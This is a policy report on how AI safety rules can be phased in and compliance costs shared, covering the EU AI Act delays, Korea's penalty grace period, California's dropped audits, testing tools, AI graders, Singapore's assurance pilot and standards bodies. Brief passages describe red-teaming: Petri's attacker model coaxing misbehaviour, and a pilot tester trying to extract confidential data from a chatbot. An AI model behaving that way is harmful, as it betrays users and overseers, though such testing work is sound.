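In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that this lack of bargaining power explains weak rules in the South better than a lack of legal skill does. Governments have to regulate technology that they depend on and can't yet replace. Peru and Vietnam have passed binding rules anyway, though Vietnam's list is so narrow that most foreign suppliers have few obligations under it.

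### Can governments enforce what they pass?

Vietnam also still had much to set up in the first months of its AI law. In May 2026, VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) warned that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to assess high-risk systems. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the online portal that providers must use to notify the ministry had not opened by early June. The government did not publish its list of high-risk systems until the end of that month. Providers of the listed systems have until March or September 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge how well the law works.

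Poorer countries may find this even harder. Africa averaged 21.79 points in the index, the lowest of any region, and Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* identifies institutional capacity, digital skills and infrastructure as the main obstacles. Auditors are also scarce. Letting providers assess themselves, as Vietnam mostly does, reduces the need for outside certifiers, but the ministry still needs people who can check whether a provider's file is true.

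## How could requirements be phased in?

A government with too few auditors and inspectors can pass a law now and introduce its requirements later. These can be phased in by date, firm size, system risk, depth of checks, or country, or after an event such as cheap testing tools becoming available. Phasing spares small firms from paying for everything at once. The main danger is that the later requirements never take effect, because the affected companies have years to lobby against them and the people they would protect may not know about them.

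### By date: how the EU missed its own deadline

Setting a fixed start date is the simplest approach. Every firm knows when its duties begin, and nobody has to judge whether conditions are right. The EU AI Act used a series of dates, with bans on certain practices from February 2025 and duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2, 2026.

Lawmakers set those dates on the assumption that technical standards would be ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would explain how to measure it. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out its own method, but a small firm needs a published one. The European standards bodies ran late, and so did the governments that had to set up national supervisors.

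In November 2025, the European Commission initially proposed dropping the fixed start date. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available for listed uses, and twelve months after for AI in regulated products. If the confirmation never came, the duties would have started on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected this mechanism. They made the two backstop dates the fixed start dates, which gave firms certainty but ruled out an earlier start.

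The listed uses therefore got 16 extra months. AI used as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, already had a later deadline and now has until August 2028. Legislators admit in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that delays in establishing standards and supervisors had made the burden "heavier than expected".

The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, 2026). By then, cautious small firms had probably started paying for compliance, while firms that bet on a delay had not, so more firms may make that bet next time.

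Another delay could well follow. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish a template for monitoring systems after sale, only three months before the duties begin. The Omnibus sets no deadline for the simplified documentation form that small firms are supposed to use.

A delay also harms people the requirements would have protected, and firms' accounts won't show that harm. Suppose a credit tool scores 2,000 applicants a month, and the high-risk duties would prevent wrongful refusals for 2% of them. A 16-month delay would then lead to 640 more people being wrongly refused credit.

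Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. A high-risk system on the market before the deadline comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those intended for private lenders have no end date. A provider might then leave a fault unfixed because fixing it would bring the whole product under the rules.

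### Starting the duties without the fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The government had refused to suspend the act's duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*), but it agreed to delay the penalties. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes a grace period of at least a year in which officials will not investigate or fine anyone except in exceptional cases.

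In principle this is better than postponing the duties, because firms can make honest mistakes while they learn and customers can already ask suppliers whether they comply. But the deferred fines are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Park (2026). A large company would hardly notice that, so the pause in investigations probably matters more. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes science ministry documents that describe the goal as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

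The grace period is due to end in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it because the detailed criteria were still unsettled. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that small firms and start-ups also said they weren't ready. Eleven months without fines had evidently not prepared them. This is partly the government's fault, since firms can't prepare for criteria that haven't been settled, but firms that expect another extension also have little reason to hurry.

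### By size of firm

The Omnibus gives smaller firms lighter versions of some duties. It extends several of these to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

| Relief | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps |
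|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documents, which outside assessors must accept | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management system in proportion to the firm's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some parts of that system | Yes, if the firm has no partner or linked companies | No |
| Lower ceiling on fines | Yes | Yes |
| Priority in the EU-level sandbox, if the Commission's AI Office sets one up | Yes | Yes |

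The simplified quality management system used to be available only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, so the Nairobi firm would have been too big to use it. A start-up may still not qualify if a bank holds a large stake in it.

The lower cap on fines may help smaller firms more than the simpler forms do. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while smaller firms face the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover therefore faces at most €3 million instead of €15 million, and a firm with €500,000 in turnover faces at most €15,000.

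The usual problem with size limits is that costs jump as soon as a company grows past them. Companies held back their growth to stay under the Sarbanes-Oxley limit, for instance. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* explains that the new category is meant to prevent this. In practice, it moves the jump in costs to 750 employees, though the jump there is fairly small because most of the reliefs only simplify paperwork. For the same reason, the reliefs save a small firm less than the list suggests. The firm still has to manage risks, check its data and let people overrule the system.

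South Korea's size thresholds do more to help foreign start-ups. According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign AI company may need a representative in Korea if it has at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in total revenue, 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in revenue from AI services, or a million Korean users a day. A small exporter would normally fall below all three. In the EU, every foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a representative, even if it has only one customer.

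The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the rules for general-purpose models, also makes allowances for size. Signatories must send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk. Under the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), small firms and small mid-caps may give less detail "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", but they have to guess how much less.

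ACT | The App Association, a trade group, had complained about this kind of vagueness in the third draft. Under that draft, model evaluations were expected to be as rigorous as work in leading scientific journals. A small firm that couldn't manage this had to notify the AI Office and negotiate an alternative, but the draft gave no examples of what the office would accept. The group asked for templates, checklists and fixed timelines. The final Code includes a fill-in form for describing a model, but the form covers the transparency rules, and the complaint was mainly about safety testing. A two-page example of an acceptable small-firm report would probably help more than permission to write a shorter report.

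### By risk or capability

Phasing by risk applies the rules to the most dangerous systems first, whoever makes them. This suits a safety law better than phasing by company size, since a 20-person firm can credit-score a million borrowers. But it requires each firm to know which risk category its product is in.

The EU's legislators concede in the Omnibus that the Act didn't make clear enough which AI counts as a "safety component" of certain products, and so providers couldn't tell whether their systems were high-risk on that basis. The new definition excludes AI used only for things like convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. South Korea has a similar problem with its "high-impact" category. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that ten months after the law took effect, critics still found it unclear who had which duties. A large company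 can ask its lawyers which requirements apply, but a small one may comply with all of them to be safe, or with none.

The Code of Practice ties its security requirement to capability. Signatories must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve, without any change to the rule, so a laboratory a year behind the leaders might never need the most expensive security.

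The word "inferior" is hard to apply because a laboratory's model could be worse than the best open one at mathematics and coding but better at virology, which would make it worth stealing. A cautious reading would require comparing the models on each dangerous ability separately, and small laboratories find such testing hard to afford. The exemption covers only security, so the laboratory still has to assess the model's other risks.

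### By depth of checking, and the audits California dropped

Regulators can also begin with simple disclosure and leave independent audits until later. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes three phases for developers of the most advanced models:

1. Developers register and report basic information. The regulator writes templates and common risk categories, and punishes nobody.
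2. Developers test their models against the common categories and report the results. Meanwhile the regulator sets standards for outside evaluators and accredits them.
3. Outside audits and adversarial tests become compulsory, along with licences and penalties.

The second phase addresses the shortage of auditors by building up the profession before anyone has to hire an auditor. But the plan depends on the third phase taking effect.

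An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists this requirement first among the provisions legislators removed to satisfy opponents. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered.

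The audit duty shows how easily a duty set years ahead can disappear, although it was never law, so no government broke a promise by dropping it. Opponents got rid of it more than four years before anyone would have had to pay for an audit, when no auditors had built a business on it and no member of the public had relied on it. Large developers must still describe how they use outside assessors, but a company that used none could simply say so.

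Small developers gained very little from the change, because the duty was aimed at large ones. They may even have lost out, since a guaranteed market for audits from 2030, funded by companies that could afford it, would have given people a reason to train as auditors and test cheaper methods.

Putting paperwork first and technical checks last also makes less sense for a small firm than for a frontier laboratory. An audit of a frontier developer may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it is natural to leave it until the end. For a small firm's credit tool, comparing error rates between men and women is cheap, while designing a quality management system costs tens of thousands of euros. The comparison is also better evidence of whether the tool is fair, so a sensible schedule for such firms would start with it.

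### By country

World trade rules have long given poorer countries more time to comply. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents and copyright, rich countries had to comply by 1996, developing countries mostly by 2000, and the least developed countries by 2006. Members have extended the 2006 deadline three times, to 2013, 2021 and 2034. A similar rule for AI would give Uganda or Rwanda longer than Kenya, which isn't on the UN's list of least developed countries.

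Repeated extensions may have been right for patents, where a delay mostly costs foreign patent owners money and can make medicines cheaper. The harm from delaying AI safety requirements would fall on a poor country's own borrowers and patients. Governments should consider that difference before copying the long deadlines.

The WTO's later agreement on customs procedures is a better model. Each developing country sorts the required reforms into those it will carry out at once, those that need more time, and those that need both time and outside help. An AI agreement could treat audits the same way. Kenya, for example, might immediately accept a duty to explain credit refusals, and accept a duty to audit credit tools once donors had helped it train auditors.

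A country can offer longer transitions of this kind only under its own laws. The EU's deadlines depend on the type of system, not on where the provider is based. It's hard to see why a borrower in Madrid should get less protection because the software came from Nairobi.

### By trigger: waiting until AI can do the compliance work

A trigger starts a duty when some condition is met, such as the confirmation of standards that the Commission proposed. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest a more ambitious "automatability trigger" in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. Under this trigger, a duty would start only when AI tools could do most of the compliance work cheaply. They agree on this although they describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate AI.

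Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model does this currently takes human experts, which a large company can manage and a small one may not. So the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed that:

- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones
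- was available to every firm covered by the law on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

The numbers are only illustrations. Unlike an exemption for small firms, the price limit would protect every developer the law covers. Software companies would also know that a cheap test will have buyers. Software can't make all compliance cheaper, though. Some tests need human testers, and if a law requires developers to wait six months before a release, software can't shorten the wait.

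The biggest problem is deciding when requirements should take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that measuring the savings would be difficult, but measuring the error rates may be even harder. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to run it on about 300 models that have the dangerous ability, and it would have to catch every one. Nobody has 300 such models, and slightly altered copies of one model wouldn't count as independent cases.

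Whoever certified the test would therefore have to use a lot of judgement. A Commerce Secretary who disliked the law could block it by never making the determination, because the sample clause sets no deadline for reviewing the test. The companies selling the test would want it certified early, while some developers, who also control the models the certifier needs for checking the test, would never want it certified. A public testing institute with no product to sell seems a safer choice of certifier, especially if it had to publish its results every year.

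O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that models might gain dangerous abilities before the tools are ready, in which case the law would take effect too late. A backstop date would limit that risk but give up the guarantee of low costs. The backstop seems clearly worth it for models that could help someone make a pathogen, but a government could reasonably wait for the tools before requiring a yearly summary.

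A country that relied on another country's certification of an auditing tool would have to check that the tool worked locally. Software that finds bias in Spanish loan files could easily miss it in Kenyan mobile-money records.

### A schedule for the firm in Nairobi

Suppose the Nairobi firm has grown to 20 people and now adapts an open-weight model to do the credit scoring itself. It sells to lenders in Kenya and wants to sell to a bank in Spain. The table's EU column follows current law, while most of the Kenyan column is a proposal.

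| Stage | In Kenya | For the EU | What protects borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. From January 2027 | Assess the impact on people's rights (already law); compare error rates by sex and region before each release; keep a record of every score | Make no sales yet; ask the model's developer for information and technical access | The lender explains every refusal and has a person reconsider it on request. The firm may not release a version that fails the test. |
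| 2. From July 2027 | Write procedures for tests, complaints and corrections; send the data protection commissioner a yearly summary | Prepare the technical documents, quality management system and monitoring plan; appoint a representative | Everything in stage 1, plus a regulator who can see complaints building up and order a correction |
| 3. From December 2, 2027 | Pay for an outside audit after 50,000 applicants or by January 2029, whichever comes first | Complete the self-assessment, register the tool and start selling; then monitor results and report serious incidents | In Spain, the full high-risk rules. In Kenya, stages 1 and 2 continue, and an independent auditor then checks the firm's claims. |

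The first stage is cheap. Its 300 hours of work would cost €2,400 at €8 an hour, a quarter of the European rate in the 2021 CEPS study. The stage also gives refused applicants a reason for the decision and a review of it, neither of which should wait for a later stage. The schedule extends Kenya's existing right to reconsideration to cases where a loan officer relied on the score.

Most of the expense comes in stage 2. The CEPS formula gives about €74,000 to €134,000 for a firm of 20 that checks its own compliance, or roughly €19,000 to €34,000 at Kenyan wages. The firm needs to spend this only if it still wants the Spanish bank as a customer. It can use the EU's simplified form if the Commission has published one by then.

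Under the Omnibus, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on what information and access the provider will get. Both can now be fined for ignoring this rule. Free open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how the rule fits with the exemption that excuses open-source developers from documenting their models for the firms that use them. The developer of an open-weight model may not reply to a firm in Nairobi, so the firm should ask for this agreement before it builds on the model.

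The firm could also sell the tool to the Spanish bank in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk rules until it made a significant change to the design. Until then, Spanish borrowers would depend on data protection law and the bank's own checks. The exemption might not last long, since lenders need to update credit models as the economy changes, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

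The Kenyan audit comes last because it needs both auditors and data that don't exist yet. Repayment records cover only people who got a loan, so they can't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. From stage 1 onwards, lenders could approve small loans for a few randomly chosen applicants the tool would reject. By 2029 the auditor could see how many of them repaid, and whether the tool had been wrong about women more often than about men.

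The threshold of 50,000 applicants ties the audit to the number of people the tool affects rather than the size of the firm. The January 2029 date stops the firm from delaying the audit by growing slowly. If no suitable auditor is available by then, the commissioner should have to publish the reason and set a new date, so that the audit can't be quietly dropped as California's was.

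## How could the costs be lowered or shared?

Free software and AI graders can make testing much cheaper, but people still have to decide what to test and what the results mean. A small developer that can't afford to hire them needs someone else to pay, and whoever pays may gain influence over the audit. The main proposals reduce different costs.

| Proposal | What it saves | What someone still has to pay for |
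|---|---|---|
| Free testing tools | Writing the test software | Choosing the tests and interpreting the results |
| Shared test records | Repeating a test that someone else has already run | Testing the firm's own version |
| AI graders | Most of the hours spent reading answers | Checking the grader |
| Mutual recognition | Second and third audits of the same product | Checks for local laws, languages and groups |
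| Public, pooled or donor money | Some or all of the firm's own spending | The same work, at someone else's expense |

### Free tools

Writing test software from scratch takes a long time, but Dias lists free tools that do much of the work. They include Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, Petri from Anthropic, and Project Moonshot from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Singaporean government agency IMDA. With Inspect, an engineer chooses a set of questions, how the model should tackle them and how to score the answers, and the software runs and logs the test. Moonshot combines ready-made benchmarks with tools for attacking a chatbot. In Petri, one AI model tries to get the model under test to behave badly, and another grades the conversations.

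Users still need basic programming skills and access to the model. If a company offers the model online, a laptop and an internet connection are enough, and the user pays for each question and answer. Users who run an open-weight model themselves need powerful chips. Dias estimates four to eight for a medium or large model and dozens for the largest. But those figures come from MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run models, so a safety test of a small model could need far fewer.

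All three tools test language models, so the Nairobi firm could use them on its Swahili explanations but not on its credit scores. For the scores it could use Aequitas, free software that compares error rates between groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Eticas used it in its hospital and child-welfare audits. Eticas and the German agency GIZ have published their assessment method, with templates and worked examples, so a new team pays only to apply it.

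However, the software may not save the most expensive hours. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests was easy compared with knowing which ones to run and how to interpret them. Singapore's free "starter kits" are meant to help with this. The newest one, for AI agents, came out in October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes its four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The kit also covers how an agent reached its result, including whether it respected its permissions. It can help a lender find wrongful refusals, but the lender or a regulator still has to decide how many are acceptable.

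### Shared test records

An AI laboratory, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run the same test on the same model. One run of PaperBench costs $9,500, so four runs would cost $38,000. If the laboratory published the full record of its run, the other three could spend their money on new questions.

The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for such records, called Every Eval Ever. It specifies which details to record about each test, and comes with software to check that records are complete and to convert logs from popular tools, including Inspect. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results to its public collection, according to Hugging Face.

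According to the same article, using each expensive run twice would save more money than all methods of shortening tests combined. This seems doubtful for agent tests, because using a run twice only halves the cost, and shortening the test can save at least as much. The claim is more convincing for tests that involve training a model, because they are much harder to shorten.

Habit is one obstacle to sharing test results. Developers often publish a single score in a PDF, without the exact prompts, settings and supporting software that another team would need. They may also keep the full record private because it would show every embarrassing failure, or because later models could train on the questions and make the test unreliable. In tests for weapons risks, the answers might also be dangerous to publish.

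An auditor also can't rely on a developer's upload alone, because the developer might have shared only its best run. Rerunning two of PaperBench's twenty papers, chosen at random, would cost about $950 and catch some false records. Shared records would help the Nairobi firm most in choosing a model to build on, but it would still have to test its own version after fine-tuning.

### How far can AI graders be trusted?

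Reading answers takes so long that many testers have an AI model grade them. Suppose 20 of the Nairobi firm's 1,000 Swahili explanations are misleading, and an AI grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

- The grader flags 18 misleading explanations and 49 good ones.
- At three minutes each, a person who knows lending needs about 3.4 hours to check all 67.
- Checking a random 100 of the other 933 takes another five hours.

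The firm has cut 50 hours of reading to a little over eight. But the random check would probably miss both of the misleading explanations that the grader overlooked. Finding no faults in 100 explanations also shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3%, so as many as 28 of the 933 explanations could be misleading, more than the grader caught. To be surer, the firm would have to read more of them, which would use up some of the time saved.

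In Singapore's 2025 testing pilot, human reviewers and AI graders were each used in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases. The organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency. Models have improved a lot since then, so AI can probably do more of the work now.

Even with better graders, a person or another well-tested program still has to read the logs to check what happened during a test. Hugging Face reported in 2026 that errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks. Such errors may make a dangerous agent look safe, for example by preventing it from opening a file it would have misused.

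### What happened in Singapore's pilot?

Between March and May 2025, Singapore piloted a small market for outside testing. In the pilot, 16 specialist firms tested AI applications from 17 organisations, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half the participants were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other places, all rich. Several of the organisations were large, including Standard Chartered bank and Changi Airport, so the pilot is weak evidence of what a twelve-person firm could manage.

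At least some testers worked for free, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), which describes the programme that followed. They gained experience and introductions to possible customers. That is a reasonable way to start a market, but testing firms can't work for free indefinitely.

Ready-made benchmarks were rarely useful, except for checking whether an application produced harmful content. The testers mostly had to design tests for each product:

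- Resaro took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and wrong numbers.
- Verify AI had a language model write questions for a road-safety chatbot, based on the document that the chatbot used.
- Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential information.
- Fairly AI checked a recruitment tool for bias using impact ratios, the measure that New York City requires.

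Each organisation in the pilot chose which risks mattered most to it. Fifteen of the tests covered accuracy and only five covered unfair bias. An organisation that pays for a test, or volunteers for one, may reasonably care most about whether its product works, but a rejected job applicant might care more about bias. The organisers didn't ask to see the results, so the pilot doesn't show how many of the AI applications were safe.

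Participants wanted tests that give the same result whoever runs them, and official recognition for good testers. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for organisations without specialist knowledge or large security budgets.

Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent "sandbox". An organisation and a tester agree their own terms, finish within three months and publish a case study, which can leave out the results. The foundation introduces them for free. In 2025 it was also working on paying part of the testers' fees, with preference for tests done in Singapore. Md Nur reported in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* (May 2026) that 30 applications had been tested since February 2025. That total probably includes the pilot's 17,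 which would leave only 13 in the following year, so free introductions don't seem to have attracted many customers.

On October 14, 2026, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing companies: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). All five had been testers in the pilot. Accreditation under the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lasts a year and covers only specified kinds of testing. The programme charges no fees, but applicants need a track record, sound finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore, so a new two-person testing firm in Kampala would struggle to qualify.

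### Who could pay?

Governments can run tests themselves and publish the results. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran tests in ten languages in 2025, its members divided the work. Singapore ran all the tests and used AI graders, and each participating member then had people check the responses. Kenya could therefore contribute people who know Swahili without running the tests itself.

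Public tests of popular models would especially help small developers, since many of them build on the same few models. If 50 firms would each have paid $10,000 for the same Swahili test, one published test could save them $490,000 in total.

Countries that need the same tests could share the cost through a regional centre. Suppose a Swahili test set costs $200,000 to create and $20,000 for each country to use. One country alone would pay $220,000, but five would pay $60,000 each. Southeast Asia already has a shared language test called SEA-HELM, and Dias suggests that developing countries also pool computing and data. Laws against moving personal data abroad would make pooling data harder. A centre could comply with some of these laws by sending its software to the hospital or lender that holds the data.

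Large developers could pay through a levy. New York already makes them share its regulator's costs. A levy of 0.01% on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year. That could pay for 17 to 33 of the lightest proposed audits of frontier developers, or more than 5,000 hiring-bias audits at the lowest New York price. Even if the companies passed the whole levy on to customers, it would add only a cent to a $100 bill. Collecting it would be harder, because most of these companies are American, and a poorer country that taxed their local sales might face the tariffs that President Trump has threatened over digital taxes. An international levy would need the companies' home governments to agree.

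The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries. Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for the fund, with a target of $3 billion, at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News (2026). UN India reports that the fund would support skills, data, affordable computing and "inclusive ecosystems". That list doesn't include audits, although auditors would benefit from the skills and computing. Dias wants the fund to make assurance a core purpose.

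The Secretary-General's report on financing the fund offers only voluntary options, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. They include contributions alongside development banks, bonds repaid from future donations, and debt forgiveness for countries that invest in AI capacity. Voluntary funding suits one-off projects such as creating a test set, but relying on it for a yearly audit requirement is riskier, because firms would still have to comply if donations stopped. Another option in the report is to pay grants only when a country achieves agreed results, which could include published audits.

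### Should development funders require audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think development banks, aid agencies and foundations could act faster than governments. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development comes to $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes an independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They want every funder to do so, with more thorough evaluations for systems that have more power over people. The project's budget would cover the cost, and the contract would guarantee, before anyone knew the findings, that they would be published.

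The $350 million to $600 million is the total for AI projects, not money set aside for audits. If funders spent 2% of it on audits, they would have $7 million to $12 million a year. Assuming each audit costs $50,000, that would pay for 140 to 240 a year. Eticas counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade. There probably aren't enough auditors yet to do that many audits, so some of the money would have to be spent on training auditors at first.

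A similar condition has worked in bank lending. In 2003 a group of banks adopted the Equator Principles, which require borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of their projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit such rules with creating a profession of assessors in developing countries. But funders have been slow to do the same for AI. The World Bank's framework for environmental and social risks doesn't mention AI. Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years, doesn't appear to require evaluations.

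If funders made an audit a condition of a grant without providing extra money, small organisations would suffer. A $50,000 audit would take 2.5% of a $2 million grant but half of a $100,000 one. Scaling the audit to a system's power over people only partly solves this, because a small grant can pay for a system that affects a million people. In that case, the funder should pay for the whole audit or not fund the system.

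The proposal also applies only to organisations that take development money. It could cover a welfare system or a farming chatbot, but it would cover the Nairobi firm only if a development bank financed one of its lenders and extended the condition to suppliers.

### What changes when someone else pays?

An auditor that depends on a firm for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. A firm that pays for its own audit can also choose an undemanding auditor, limit what the auditor examines and keep a bad report private. Singapore's sandbox leaves most of these choices to the organisation that built or uses the application. That is fine for an organisation looking for its own faults, but it gives the public little reason to trust the application.

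When the company behind a model pays, it may influence which model people use and how they test it. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries, including credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard praise its ambition but worry that many projects will depend on one company's model and that company's tests, and will face an uncertain future when the credits end. They suggest also funding independent evaluations and free tests that work with any model. Petri raises less of this concern because anyone can inspect its code and use it on other companies' models.

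A donor that also paid for the system has its own conflict of interest, because an unfavorable audit would make its decision to fund the system look foolish. The child-welfare audit, which the system's funder requested, is still unpublished.

Medical research suggests that public records can greatly affect what studies report. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register trials in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that fall, but registration made it harder to change a trial's goal after seeing the results.

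A pooled fund could deal with several of these conflicts. Firms, governments and donors would pay into it, and the fund would choose the auditor, pay a fixed fee and publish the report. The audited firm could have 60 days to fix dangerous faults before publication, and could ask the fund to remove trade secrets but not bad results. It couldn't choose an auditor who already knows its product, so the audit might take longer. Governments and donors shouldn't control the fund either, because they commission AI systems too.

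### Could one audit serve several markets?

A firm that sells in three countries may have to pay for three mostly overlapping audits. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the work of auditors approved by the others. If the Nairobi firm needed a separate $7,200 management audit for each of three markets, it would pay $21,600. If it needed only one audit, plus $1,500 of extra checks for each of the other two markets, it would pay $10,200.

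Some local checks would still be needed. An Indian regulator would want to know about caste bias, for example, which an auditor in Nairobi wouldn't normally test for. The EU AI Act lets the firm assess its own credit tool, so recognition wouldn't save it an audit fee there, but recognition might make a Kenyan certificate credible to the Spanish bank.

Existing arrangements are much more limited. Singapore and the United States have published a "crosswalk" that matches parts of their AI frameworks, according to the AI Verify Foundation. A company can use it to avoid repeating some paperwork, but it doesn't oblige either country to accept the other's audits. Recognizing foreign audits also requires auditors in different countries to reach similar results on the same system, or firms will go wherever the checks are weakest. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and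 adversarial testing, partly to make results comparable, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

Kenya's accreditation body would need staff who can tell a sound AI test from a poor one. It would have to inspect auditors regularly, suspend bad ones and let foreign accreditors examine its work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest regional accreditation bodies, which could spread these costs over several countries. Dias warns that very demanding entry requirements could put auditors in the Global South out of business. Many of these auditors have followed unusual career paths and find internationally recognised qualifications hard to get.

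Recognition could also bring large foreign auditors into Nairobi, since they would no longer need separate approval there. The firm might get a cheaper audit, but local auditors might lose customers. Kenya could limit that loss by having local specialists do the checks on language and ethnic bias, which a visiting auditor would probably do badly.

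## Who sets international AI safety standards?

A committee with members from 75 countries writes the main international standards for AI, including ISO/IEC 42001. About a third of those members are developing countries, but people from rich countries hold 17 of the committee's 19 leading posts. The standards are voluntary until a law or a customer requires them, and by then a small firm can't change the text. Summits, the United Nations and a network of government testing bodies also shape how countries test and regulate AI. Developing countries have gained seats in some of these forums since 2024, but there is little sign yet that they decide what the texts contain.

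### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies, one per country. Their joint committee on AI is SC 42. Countries can join it as participating members, which are expected to vote on drafts, or as observing members, which can read and comment on them.

ISO/IEC 42001 took more than four years to develop. The early dates below come from the meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee.

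1. In October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group on a standard for managing AI.
2. It approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020, and the project itself that October.
3. Experts nominated by the national bodies wrote the drafts in a working group. The national bodies sent comments, and the experts answered them.
4. The national bodies voted. A standard needs approval from at least 75% of those that vote.
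5. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* describes this as a double layer of consensus, first among experts and then among countries. The process is slow, but the result is more likely to work in many places. Each country has one vote, so Rwanda's counts as much as the United States'. But countries vote at the end, after the experts have settled most of the wording, so a country that sent no experts can do little except approve or reject the text.

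The World Bank and ISO surveyed 116 national standards bodies about their participation across all subjects, not only AI. The first two columns of figures are averages for 2024, and the last is their ratio.

| Income group | ISO and IEC committees joined | Delegates sent to ISO committee meetings | Delegates per committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Lower-middle | 41 | 14 | 0.3 |
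| Upper-middle | 125 | 65 | 0.5 |
| High | 228 | 525 | 2.3 |

Poor countries therefore join few committees and often send nobody to the ones they have joined. The gap in participation may be wider than the survey shows, because only 13 of the 24 low-income members answered it, and those were probably the more active ones.

Online meetings reduce travel costs, and about half of the roughly 250 people at an SC 42 plenary now attend remotely. But the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, makes its decisions by email, and 80% of its participants in 2024 still came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on its work, and the organisation estimates that newcomers need 15 to 20 years to understand its processes well.

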